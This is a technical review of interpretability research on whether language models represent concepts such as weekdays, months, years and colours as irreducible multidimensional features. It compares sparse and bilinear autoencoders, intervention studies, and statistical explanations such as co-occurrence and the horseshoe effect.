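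In another test, Dalili and Mahdavi used artificial data whose features had known dimensions. They compared a conventional autoencoder with one that groups directions in sets of 16, both with 64 active coordinates. The conventional autoencoder captured 99.5% of the variance within one-dimensional features, against 97.8% for the grouped one. For 16-dimensional features, the grouped one did better, capturing 95.6% against 92.6%. GPT-2 looks more like the low-dimensional case, since single directions did better at every sparsity they tested. This is mild evidence that features with many dimensions do not dominate the layer. There could still be a modest number of rings, because they would hardly affect an average over all tokens.

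In Mistral 7B, the grouped autoencoder scored 95.1% with 80 active coordinates, while the conventional one scored 94.1% with about 285. The conventional one was an older published autoencoder with an L1 penalty, so the difference could come from how the two select their active units rather than from the use of subspaces.

### Quadratic latents

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, let the dimension vary by changing what a latent computes. A conventional latent takes the dot product of the activation with one direction and applies a threshold. A bilinear latent multiplies two dot products:

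f(x) = (l·x)(r·x)

This is a quadratic function of the activation, and sums of such latents give other quadratic functions. For example, one latent with l and r both along the first axis computes x₁², and another with both along the second axis computes x₂². Their sum, x₁² + x₂², is constant on every circle around the origin, so together they can measure distance from the centre of a ring. Other combinations describe cones and paraboloids. The autoencoder learns these latents by reconstructing all the products of pairs of coordinates, xᵢxⱼ, instead of the coordinates themselves.

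We can compute a latent's dimension from its weights, without running the model on text. Any combination of latents has the form xᵀQx for some symmetric matrix Q, and the combination depends on as many dimensions as Q has nonzero eigenvalues. For a single latent whose l and r have length 1 and cosine *c*, the only eigenvalues that can be nonzero are (c + 1)/2 and (c − 1)/2. The latent depends on two dimensions unless l and r lie along the same line, in which case one of these eigenvalues is zero. Latents can therefore become one-dimensional, which is an advantage over groups of fixed width.

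The contours of a quadratic function can differ in shape from the data, so one still has to look at where the activations lie. For example, x₁² + x₂² has circular contours even if the activations form a Gaussian cloud, which is separable.

Dooms and Gauderis illustrate the method with four subspaces. In one, tokens related to "new" form an off-centre triangle, and in another, the first digits of years form an off-centre circle. Dooms and Gauderis interpret the other two, which concern subordinating conjunctions and the negation of verbs, as linear concepts, possibly in superposition. Only two of the four are therefore nonlinear by their reading, and four chosen examples are too few to estimate how common nonlinear subspaces are.

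The later paper *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* includes a histogram that is probably the closest thing to a distribution of feature dimensions for a language model. Most of the features are one-dimensional, with a long tail of higher dimensions. But the histogram is based on variance, so it doesn't show whether the multidimensional features are irreducible.

### Evidence from image models

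A distribution centred near three dimensions would make multidimensional features the norm, and one study found a result of this kind for images. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained block-sparse featurizers, which also select groups of directions, on the image model DINOv3. They measured each block's stable rank, which is its total variance divided by the variance along its strongest direction. The stable rank equals one if the block uses a single direction and the number of dimensions if it uses all of them equally.

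The mean stable rank levelled off near three, even when each block had 16 dimensions available. Blocks with two to four dimensions also gave a shorter description of the activations than single directions did.

An average stable rank of three could mean that every block has a stable rank of three, or that half have one and the other half five. Stable rank also treats low-variance directions differently from the 90% rule that Dalili and Mahdavi used. Suppose a block has one strong direction and nine others with a tenth of its variance each. Its stable rank is 1.9, but it needs nine directions to reach 90% of the variance. The three dimensions in DINOv3 are therefore not comparable with the effective rank of 4.2 for planted lines, and neither figure shows whether a block is irreducible.

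Some blocks hold a single multidimensional feature. In InceptionV1, an older image model, earlier work had found many neurons and latents that each detect curves of a particular orientation. Fel and colleagues found one block that covers every orientation. As the orientation turns through a full circle, the block's output goes around once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These planes hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. One angle determines all six coordinates, so they are far from independent. If the variance is split evenly within each plane, the block's stable rank is only about 3.4.

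Other blocks may combine unrelated features. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) tested grouped units on annotated regions of images, and selected groups from the comparison methods mixed unrelated regions. Counting the dimensions of such a group would treat several features as one.

These results don't transfer directly to language models. Fel and colleagues note that the roughly three dimensions may reflect the spatial nature of visual tasks, and they suspect that block sparsity, applied directly, would be a poor match for language.

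### Dividing the whole space

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the activation space into subspaces instead of learning a large dictionary of them. Its method searches for the division that minimises the distance between neighbouring activations within each subspace. This tends to separate independent variables, because two of them in the same subspace spread the points over an area, which puts neighbours further apart than they would be along either variable alone.

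Of these methods, this one most resembles the separability condition, and the subspaces it finds are less dependent on each other and mostly interpretable. But low dependence between subspaces doesn't show that each one is irreducible, since a subspace could contain further independent parts. The paper lists as a limitation that the division is not fine-grained enough.

A division of this kind also can't count features under superposition. GPT-2's 768 dimensions can hold at most 384 separate subspaces of two or more dimensions, while the dictionaries above contain thousands of units. Most of the subspaces would have to hold many features each, so we can infer little from their dimensions about the dimension of any one feature.

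## Do searches that start from a known concept show a widespread structure?

The methods described so far search for multidimensional features without specifying in advance what the features represent. In many other studies, researchers pick a concept, write prompts that step through its values, and look at the shape the activations form. They almost always find a curve or a surface. Weekdays and months have the strongest evidence that a model uses the shape, so they show how much this kind of study can establish about one concept.

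### Interventions on days and months

Engels and colleagues wrote 49 weekday prompts, such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", by combining each day with delays of one to seven days. They wrote 144 month prompts in the same way. They counted the day or month that the model scored highest as its answer.

| | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
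| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Giving the same answer every time | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 has both circles, but its accuracy on the calendar tasks is about what it would get by always giving the same answer. The two larger models can do these tasks but fail on the same sums in plain notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

To test whether the larger models use the circle, the researchers kept the first five principal components of the activations on the day's token. They then fitted a linear map, which they called a circular probe, from these five coordinates to two, so that each day landed as close as possible to its place on a circle. As in their test of the plane found by clustering, they moved the activation to another day's or month's point and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. They did this 294 times for weekdays and 1,584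 times for months.

In the early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing all of the layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day. Two numbers are therefore enough to set the day the model uses. The effect fades at around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

Intervening on the circle also usually worked better than a baseline that replaced all five principal components. That comparison is less fair because the baseline left the rest of the activation unchanged, so traces of the original day could remain there. The circle intervention erased those traces.

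The probe is also rather flexible. With five coordinates and only seven days, a linear map could reproduce up to about five sixths of a ring's variance even if the days were arranged at random. The plane found by clustering latents is a stricter test because its two coordinates would reproduce only about a third. The plane did nearly as well as the probe at layer 8 and far better when moved to layer 6, so the ring is not just a product of the fit.

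Engels and colleagues also set the activation to points that no real day occupies, using a grid of 100 angles and distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. In layer 5 of Mistral 7B, the answer depended on the angle. This would happen if the angle encodes the day, but seven separate day detectors with directions spread around the plane could also produce this pattern.

To see whether the ring could hold values between the seven days, the researchers gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early version lay closer to Sunday and the late version closer to Tuesday. This supports a continuous representation of time, although the researchers only plotted these points and did not test whether the model uses them.

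### Where the addition happens

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "two days from Monday" by adding the numbers in base 10 and then converting the sum back into a month or a day, rather than by rotating Monday two steps around the ring.

They trained a search for small subspaces that each carry one variable, such as the starting month. Copying the values in such a subspace from one prompt to another should change the answer as if only that variable had changed. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could swap the starting month and the delay separately with over 95% accuracy. Just after it, they could no longer swap the two cleanly, and the answer had appeared instead. The starting month formed a circle on its own token throughout, but the answer did not reliably form one on the last token until layers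 22 to 25.

The most direct evidence comes from copying between different tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the subspace from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, the sum of 6 and 8 (August is the eighth month). Sometimes it output 114, perhaps because calendar sums never need a hundreds digit. Over 60% of these interventions gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were 100 too high. The model also represented 9 and 21 differently at this stage, although both correspond to September. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a month prompt, made it answer "February".

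For these questions, the model uses the calendar ring to represent the input and output, and does the calculation elsewhere. This weakens the claim by Engels and colleagues that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in such tasks. Their intervention results are still consistent with it, because the interventions altered the day's representation before the model had converted it to a number. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and caution that others may work differently.

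The calculation itself uses more circles. Earlier work had found that models represent a number *n* by sines and cosines that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. Feucht and colleagues found the same periods in the calendar tasks, and traced the sums to 28 neurons in that layer's feed-forward part, about 0.2% of its total. Switching off these neurons cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Bhalla and colleagues describe the same model's representation of years as a helix, which combines a circle with a direction for overall size.

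These number circles are hard to count. The one with period 2 is really a line, because the sine of πn is zero for every whole number n. The other five each span a plane, which makes 11 dimensions in total. A whole number's place on the period-100 circle determines its place on all the others, so the statistical definition would probably merge them into one 11-dimensional feature. But the 28 neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period, that write in perpendicular directions, which suggests six features, five of them multidimensional. The same mechanism could therefore add either one or five irreducible multidimensional features to a count.

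### Nine concepts in Llama-3.1-8B

The broadest case that this structure is widespread comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who looked at nine concepts in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For most concepts, they filled in a template, recorded the activation on the last token of each text, and plotted the principal components. For formality, sentence length and political bias, they used existing datasets or variations on them.

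| Concept | Texts | Template or source | Shape, in the paper's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | about 900 | "The hex code … is for the color" | paraboloid |
| Temperature | 150 | "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" | line |
| Age | 99 | "They are … years old." | line |
| Geography | about 4,000 | "The geographical coordinates … are in the country of" | hierarchical tree |
| Days | 420 | a time of day followed by a weekday | circle |
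| Years | 199 | "The date is …" | helix |
| Formality | 1,000 | texts rated for formality | line |
| Sentence length | 5,000 | Wikipedia text | line |
| Political bias | varies | model-written variations on a dataset | one-dimensional, continuous |

In the plots, nearby points have similar meanings. But the paper describes five of the nine concepts as lines or one-dimensional. A line may still bend through several dimensions, so the label could refer only to its intrinsic dimension. Some of the other shapes might also be reducible. For example, a tree whose branches lie on separate axes would be a mixture, like the breeds of dog. The plots therefore show that the model arranges these concepts in an orderly way, but not how many are irreducible multidimensional features.

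Bhalla and colleagues also steered the model along five of the shapes. For temperature, they divided the range into bins, found the average activation in each, and moved a prompt's activation in small steps from one average to the next. After each step, they had the model continue the phrase ", which is" and recorded the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order. Moving from Wednesday to Thursday had a similar effect on the probabilities of the names of days.

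This shows that the activations influence the model's output. For temperature and age, however, it is little evidence for a second dimension, because pushing along a single direction from cold to hot could also produce a smooth change. A better test would compare the curved path with a straight one between the same endpoints. Halfway along the straight path, the model's answers should become uncertain or wrong if it uses the curve, but should pass through the middle values normally if it uses a single direction. Days and colours are more informative, because a single direction cannot capture the order of items around a closed ring.

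### Distances along a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask why a concept would form a curve. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two. If each value maps continuously to its own direction in activation space, the representation must have the same topology as the concept, so a cyclic concept forms a loop and an ordered one forms an open curve. If cosine similarity also falls steadily with distance for nearby values, lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept.

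Modell and colleagues tested this on colours and calendar dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on the years of the 20th century in GPT-2, using the cluster of latents that Engels and colleagues had found. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Distances along the curve did not match the number of years between two dates, because later years were further apart. They matched a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, a year at the end of the century spans nearly six times the distance of one at the start. The order is strong evidence of real structure, but the scale is weaker evidence because Modell and colleagues chose it after finding that the simpler one did not fit.

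They also plotted the weekday and month rings from Mistral 7B in three dimensions. The rings bend noticeably through the third dimension, so a flat circle is only part of the shape. In the text embeddings, later components that they had set aside often showed clear structure too. A feature counted as a two-dimensional circle may therefore have more than two dimensions.

### How word statistics could produce curves

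If the same cause produces all these shapes, a few examples might be enough to show that the shapes are common. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) propose in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that the cause is how often words appear near one another.

Their theory concerns word embeddings, which learn only from pairs of words that occur close together. For words *i* and *j*, the relevant quantity is approximately

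log [ Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ) ]

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two occur together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. It is positive if they appear together more often than chance would give. Earlier work had shown that the embeddings store the strongest patterns in the table of these values.

The main assumption, translation symmetry, is that this quantity depends only on the distance between words on a common scale. March and May should be related in the same way as August and October. Karkada and colleagues found that this assumption fits real text well for months and historical years. If the words are also evenly spaced on a cycle, the assumption implies that each principal component is a sine or cosine wave around the cycle. The slowest waves usually have the largest amplitude. The first two components go around once per cycle and form a circle, the next pair goes around twice,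 and so on.

For concepts with two ends, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open curve whose later components add ripples. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* found a rippled curve in a model's count of the characters in the current line. The model uses this count to decide when to break the line. For places, the theory predicts a curved sheet. Karkada and colleagues tested this on the 48 contiguous US states and found that the leading components varied slowly across the map, as expected.

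The predictions also held for text-embedding models and for activations in large language models, although the proofs cover only word embeddings. One experiment suggests that the structure is robust. The researchers took statistics for a 25,000-word Wikipedia vocabulary and removed all information about which months occur together. The resulting 1,000-dimensional embeddings still arranged the months in a circle (leaving out "May", which has other meanings). The months kept their order because many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more with December, and "beach", which occurs more with August. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

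The theory even predicts how many dimensions such a feature should have. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between two dates falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. For a cycle, the variance of the *n*th pair of components is then proportional to

1 / (1 + π²σ²n²)

where σ is how far apart two words can be, as a fraction of half the cycle, before the association falls to about a third. The larger σ is, the closer the variances come to being proportional to 1/n². In that limit, the first circle holds 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. With a smaller σ, the first circle holds even less. The corresponding formula for an open scale has the same limit, with single components instead of pairs, so one direction should never hold more than 61% of the variance. (The limit is slightly higher for short scales, about 65% for one with five values.)

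By this account, every ordered concept should spread over several dimensions. Its components are all functions of the same position on the scale, so they depend on one another and the feature is not separable. If the theory held for all the ordered concepts a model represents, irreducible multidimensional features would be common among them, including those usually described as lines.

But bracket depth is an ordered concept that doesn't fit, with over 90% of its variance along one line. The theory doesn't strictly cover bracket depth, sentence length or formality, because no set of words names their values. A language model has to compute such properties from context and may store them in whatever form later layers need.

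The theory also explains why a curve can exist without being used. Word embeddings have no later layers and do no calendar arithmetic, yet the months form a circle in them. It is therefore unsurprising that GPT-2 contains circles it doesn't use.

### What the choice of concepts leaves out

Researchers chose days, months, years, colours, ages and temperatures because people already think of them as cycles or scales. This is a sensible way to find examples, but its success rate is almost useless for estimating how common such features are. These studies would succeed every time even if a model had a curve for every ordered concept and a single direction for each of its other features.

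The prompts narrow the search further. If 150 sentences differ only in the temperature they mention, temperature causes nearly all the differences between their activations, so the leading principal components mostly capture it. In ordinary text, many other things vary too, and temperature may account for a tiny part of the total variance. The prompts therefore show that the model can arrange temperatures in order when nothing else changes, but not how often that arrangement is active in ordinary text or how large it is compared with other features.

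Researchers also choose which values of a concept to include. Before plotting colours, Modell and colleagues removed those with low saturation or high brightness, as well as some outliers. Greys and pastels belong near the middle of a colour wheel, so removing them helps turn a filled disc into a loop. Bhalla and colleagues, who used a different model and set of colours, found a bowl-shaped surface instead.

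Principal component analysis itself tends to produce curves. If activations change gradually along a scale, so that neighbouring values have similar activations and distant values do not, the first two components usually form an arc or a horseshoe. Karkada and colleagues describe this effect mathematically. Almost any smoothly varying quantity should therefore produce an arc in a plot, whether or not the model uses the second dimension.

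Even so, the rings are unlikely to be accidental. Seven days placed at random around a ring would be in calendar order, in either direction, only one time in 360. For the 12 months, the chance is about one in 20 million. The selection problem affects how far the result generalises to other features, and a better fit for the months would not solve it.

All nine concepts in the gallery have an orderly shape, but the paper does not list any concepts that the researchers tried and dropped, so the procedure's failure rate is unknown. Even if the nine were a random sample of ordered concepts with none omitted, a true success rate of 72% would still produce nine successes out of nine 5% of the time. Unordered concepts, such as surnames, would make a useful control, but they would also spread over several dimensions in a plot, so the comparison would need a test of irreducibility as well as a search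 for curves.

Modell and colleagues acknowledge that their "manual" approach, which starts from a guess about the distances within a concept, does not scale. They give emotions as an example of a concept for which nobody has a reasonable starting guess. Studies of known concepts therefore cannot find multidimensional features whose shape or meaning nobody has thought of, so they may also miss a large class of features.

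### Are the chosen cases typical?

Someone who thinks these features are ubiquitous can reply that the choice of examples matters less if a general mechanism explains them. If language statistics lead models to represent months, years and places along curves for the same reason, models should represent other ordered concepts along curves too, including those nobody has plotted.

This is a good reply for concepts that the mechanism covers. The theory made new predictions about the waves in later components, and word embeddings of calendar years matched them. The same shapes also appear in very different kinds of model. I would therefore expect an untested cycle with many related words to form a ring. Feucht and colleagues recovered a circle for the hours of the day when they fitted one.

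Less prominent concepts may have weaker structure, though. In the theory, each wave gets stronger as more words carry information about the scale, and thousands of words do so for time of year, compared with very few for sandpaper grades. An embedding of limited size keeps only the strongest patterns, so a minor scale should lose its fastest waves first and might keep only the slowest, which for an open scale is a single direction. Most of the chosen concepts are prominent, so they probably have more dimensions than a typical ordered concept.

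The symmetry assumption can also accommodate some concepts that at first seem to violate it. GPT-2 spaces recent years farther apart than early ones, which breaks the symmetry if time is measured in years, but measuring time on a logarithmic scale restores it. If researchers can choose the scale after seeing the data, the theory fits more concepts but makes fewer firm predictions about any of them.

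Most importantly, the mechanism applies to concepts with a continuous scale. Karkada and colleagues build on a related theory of yes-or-no attributes, such as male or female, which predicts straight directions and the parallelogram of "man, woman, king, queen". They do not explain hierarchical concepts. Even if every ordered concept forms an irreducible curve, the overall share of irreducible features depends on how many of a model's features represent a position on a scale and how many represent whether something is present. Neither the theory nor the gallery provides these counts.

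## Could the apparent cases be arrangements of one-dimensional features?

A ring of weekdays could be a single two-dimensional feature or seven one-dimensional features arranged in order. In the second case, the model has a separate direction for each day. Days that appear in similar texts have slightly similar directions, and principal component analysis turns those similarities into a ring.

Seven almost unrelated features, one for each day of the week, can produce a tidy ring in a plot. Suppose their directions are perpendicular, except that those of neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.02. Without noise, the first two principal components place the days at the corners of a regular heptagon, in calendar order. That plane holds 34.4% of the variance between the days, compared with 33.3% for any plane if all the directions were perpendicular.

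The two readings differ in how many dimensions the seven days span. If no day's direction is a combination of the others, the days span six dimensions around their average, and some coordinate is zero for six of the days and nonzero for the seventh. The days are then a mixture, like the breeds of dog, however similar their directions are. A flat ring spans only two dimensions. The rings in Mistral 7B bend into at least a third, but intervening in a single plane was enough to change the model's answers.

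Averaging two days would distinguish the readings more sharply. On a flat ring, the average of Monday and Wednesday points toward Tuesday, with a dot product of 0.62 with Tuesday and 0.39 with each of the other two. With seven nearly perpendicular directions, the average has a dot product of 0.50 with Monday and Wednesday and only 0.02 with Tuesday. If a model given this average answered as though the day were Tuesday, it would be hard to argue that each weekday has its own separate feature.

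### The discussions of 2024

The dispute goes back to two informal pieces written soon after Engels and colleagues reported circular features. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argued that the important finding was the order of the days, because the superposition hypothesis doesn't explain why one direction should lie between two particular others. It is less surprising that the days resemble each other or share a subspace.

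Mendel imagined a perfect autoencoder with a perfect description of every latent. Someone could use the descriptions to build a substitute activation space in which the same features are active on the same text but their directions are random. The directions would lack the calendar order, and the space would be less usable for a model. Adding the true directions to the descriptions would fix this, but nobody understands a large table of directions well enough for it to count as an explanation.

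One could keep the one-dimensional features and add a list of how similar each pair is. In a later review of the post, Scherlis objected that this concedes the point, because the full set of correlations contains nearly everything of interest in the geometry. The two descriptions can then fit equally well, but the ring is shorter because it describes the twelve months with 12 positions on a circle instead of 66 pairwise similarities.

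Olah took up the question in Anthropic's updates the following month. He thought any multidimensional feature could plausibly be described as a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together. He proposed continuity as a reason to prefer the multidimensional description, for example if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. He also asked whether some set of directions within the shape is more natural than the others, since that would favour the one-dimensional description.

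Engels and colleagues found intermediate positions for early and late Monday, but separate features could also produce them. A phrase about late Monday might activate the Monday feature strongly and the Tuesday feature weakly, and the sum would lie between the two. The continuity test is more convincing if later layers process the intermediate position as a time of day rather than as uncertainty about the day.

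The evidence from the latents is mixed. According to one comment on Mendel's post, the weekday latents in layer 7 of GPT-2 tend to respond to several days with different strengths, as expected if they tiled a ring. But the seven latents that Clarke and colleagues found in layer 0 each responded to a single day. GPT-2 could represent the days as separate features in layer 0 and combine them by layer 7, although the two observations come from different autoencoders.

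*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives the name "strong feature hypothesis" to the general doctrine behind the one-dimensional reading. In a comment on that post, its author defines a feature as a direction with a specific function, and says the hypothesis implies that any mechanism can usefully be broken down into such directions. A mechanism that is difficult to express this way would count against the hypothesis. By that standard, a plot of a ring is little evidence either way, and the evidence has to come from how later layers use the ring.

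### Circles from words that occur together

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the months are separate features by construction, and the months still formed a circle.

They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, leaving out common function words. Each sample covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded only which of these words appeared. A small autoencoder then compressed the 10,000 yes-or-no values into *m* numbers and rebuilt them as

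ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

where f is the list of values, each column of W is one word's direction, b is an offset for each word, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

January appears with February and December more often than with August. With *m* = 1,000, the first two principal components of the twelve month directions formed a circle in calendar order. Yet a linear decoder could recover which months were present with an R² of 0.98. A linear decoder can't recover twelve separate yes-or-no values from two coordinates, so the directions don't all lie in one plane, and the circle is a projection of twelve one-dimensional features.

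In the usual account of superposition, overlap between directions is noise that a network keeps small. Prieto and colleagues show that overlap can help when features are correlated. For example, the direction for "December" partly activates "Christmas", which is often correct. When all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. The autoencoder relies almost completely on overlap to reconstruct "Beatles". It can hardly reconstruct the word when no other word is present, but context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the samples that contained it.

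Sharing directions also makes the weights smaller. If each of *d* words has its own direction of length one, the squared weights add up to *d*. Projecting these directions onto the *m* strongest patterns reduces the total to *m*, here a tenth of *d*. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the shared arrangement.

The circle also depends on how tightly the autoencoder compresses the features. In an artificial example with 12 features correlated in a cycle, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle when *m* was below 6 and in opposite pairs when *m* was between 6 and 10. With *m* = 12, every feature could have its own perpendicular direction, and the circle disappeared. In the Wikipedia version, the circle of months disappeared as *m* grew, while the Roman numerals from one to ten stayed in order up to larger values of *m*.

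So co-occurrence can produce circles without any multidimensional feature. It is less clear whether it produced the circles in language models. Storing each month separately helps the autoencoder because a sample of 20 paragraphs can mention several months, whereas the token "March" names only one. A language model also has to predict text from its activations, not just reconstruct a list of words.

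Prieto and colleagues distinguish *presence-coding* features, which record whether something is there, from *value-coding* features, which record a quantity. They trained a network to give the direction from one US city to another, using 1,000 cities and showing each pair only once, so that no two cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate subspace lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing that subspace lowered it to 22%.

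One proposed test is whether a shape matches the co-occurrence of its parts. If the shape appears without any co-occurrence, the model must have learned it for the task. Weekdays and months don't give a clear answer because they co-occur in a cyclic pattern and the calendar task is also cyclic. An invented cycle of unfamiliar names would be a better test case. A model could be trained to step around the cycle on text where every pair of names appears together equally often. If a ring still formed, it would be value-coding.

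### Arcs from any ordered set

Principal component analysis tends to plot ordered data as an arc, which statisticians have known for decades as the horseshoe effect. It happens when the similarity between points fades with their distance along the ordering, so that all distant pairs look about equally far apart.

The table shows this with five points. Neighbours have a similarity of 0.5, and each further step halves it. The last two columns give each point's position on the first two principal components. *A Horseshoe for Multidimensional Scaling* analyses similarity matrices of this type.

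| | A | B | C | D | E | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.62 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.48 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.56 |
| D | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| E | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The first component puts the points in order, and the second separates the ends from the middle. Plotted together, they form a U and account for 70% of the variance. For vectors of length one, the squared distance from A is 1 to B, 1.5 to C and 1.88 to E. On a straight line these would be in the ratio 1 to 4 to 16, but E is barely further from A than C is, so the points can't lie on a line. EMBL's *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling* gets the same shape by starting with points on a line and capping the large distances, and the line bends more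 when the cap is lower.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, applied multidimensional scaling to 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. The resulting plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party. In their model, each politician has only one property, a position between left and right. They proved that if similarity falls exponentially with the distance between two politicians' positions, the components are approximately sine and cosine waves. A wave of frequency *a* has a strength of about 1/(1 + a²), the same form that Karkada and colleagues derived for months and years.

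This effect could account for the arc-like plots of temperature, age and the 20th-century years in GPT-2. A strong enough bend could also make an open scale look nearly closed. But an open scale can't explain the weekday and month rings, because their ends meet. If A and E were also neighbours, with similarities that wrapped around, the same calculation would give a regular pentagon containing 72% of the variance. The closed rings therefore require cyclic similarities, which weekdays and months have in ordinary text.

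A principal component plot can look structured even without smooth similarity across a real scale. *The purposeful drunkard* shows that this happens with random walks in many dimensions, although each step is independent of the last. Researchers who vary a value in a prompt across a range should therefore compare the resulting curve with one from a random walk.

An arc in the plot does, however, show that the activations curve, because principal component analysis rotates and projects them but doesn't bend them. It is still unclear whether the model uses the second coordinate. A straight steering path from A to E, like the one suggested for temperature, would test this. Its midpoint, at (0, 0.43), has the same first coordinate as C but a second coordinate of the opposite sign, so a model that uses only the first coordinate should treat the two points alike.

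### Years as digits and decades

Bhalla and colleagues found separate digit and decade latents for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that years might be a combination of simpler features. If every year in a century is equally frequent, the last digit is independent of the decade. If the model also stores the two in perpendicular subspaces, the year is separable, and the definition counts it as at least two features.

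This is consistent with their description of the years as a helix. If the circular part of the helix repeats every ten years, the angle depends only on the last digit, and the distance along the axis is ten times the decade plus the digit. The helix is then exactly the sum of a digit part and a decade part. The digit part could still be an irreducible circle, in which case the years would consist of a two-dimensional feature and a one-dimensional one.

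Whether the two parts are independent depends on how precisely the model stores the position along the axis. A position stored only to the decade gives no information about the last digit, but if the exact year is stored, the position also determines that digit (3.3 bits), and the parts are not separable.

The autoencoder could have introduced the division into digits and decades itself. A comment on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* points out that two features which always occur together span a plane with infinitely many possible pairs of axes, and that the true pair can't be identified from the activations. Years are less ambiguous because each digit occurs with every decade. An L1 penalty would also favor one latent per year over the division. If the digit and decade vectors have length one and are at right angles, the penalty would be 2 for two active latents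 and 1.41 for a single latent representing the whole year. The division appeared anyway, which suggests that it reflects something in the activations, or that latents for a hundred separate years would have taken up too much of the dictionary.

The tokenizer could be a simpler explanation. Llama 3.1 splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so a four-digit year such as 1987 becomes two tokens, "198" for the decade and "7" for the last digit. The split between decade and last digit could therefore come from tokenization and have little to do with how the model represents time.

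In GPT-2, a year is usually one token, and the representations of years look more like a single curve. On the logarithmic scale that Modell and colleagues fitted, the step from 1983 to 1987 is nearly twice as long as the step from 1953 to 1957. If an activation were the sum of a part for the decade and a part for the final digit, the two steps would be identical. Running this comparison on the full activations of both models would show how much of each year's representation is such a sum and how much depends on the particular combination of decade and digit.

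### Splitting and hierarchy

Most clusters of similar latents are probably unrelated to rings. When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent, which is called feature splitting. A latent for sports might become separate latents for football, tennis and golf. Their directions are similar because they share a component for sports in general.

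Suppose each latent's direction is the sum of a shared part and a part unique to that latent, with all these parts equal in length and at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, just enough for the Mistral search to link them. Three such latents form a triangle in a plot and four form a tetrahedron, so a search for simplexes will find some even if each category is a separate yes-or-no feature. Levinson tried to rule this out through a comparison with the best single latent.

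The way Engels and colleagues chose their clusters may have favoured such groups. In a comment on Mendel's post, one of them explained that they plotted the 500 GPT-2 clusters with the highest average cosine similarity between latents. That average is 0.42 for seven latents around a ring whose offset equals its radius, because latents on opposite sides have low similarity, and 0.50 for seven siblings with equal shared and private parts. The 500 clusters they left out could therefore contain more wide rings than the plotted ones suggest.

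Compression can also group related words without a hierarchy of features. Prieto and colleagues saw clear clusters of sports, verbs and names at *m* = 200. The clusters weakened at *m* = 800, then returned when the researchers added weight decay.

Unlike the members of a ring, siblings have no order. Swapping football and golf in the example would leave all the distances unchanged, but swapping Monday and Thursday would put a ring of weekdays out of order. One can therefore tell siblings from a ring by checking whether the distances between members of a cluster are all about equal or graded. An irregular tree would also have unequal distances, because football is closer to rugby than to chess, but it would need more dimensions as it gained branches. A ring fits in the same few dimensions however many members it has.

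### Do the same latents come back?

If a circle has no natural axes, autoencoders trained from different random seeds should divide it differently. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain much of the known disagreement between such autoencoders. Researchers can now test this with large comparisons of autoencoders, which would help address Olah's question about natural directions within a shape.

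Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, where the weekday, month and year circles were found. Each had 16,384 latents and kept 64 active per token. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a latent whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the latents recurred in nearly every run and 10% in almost none.

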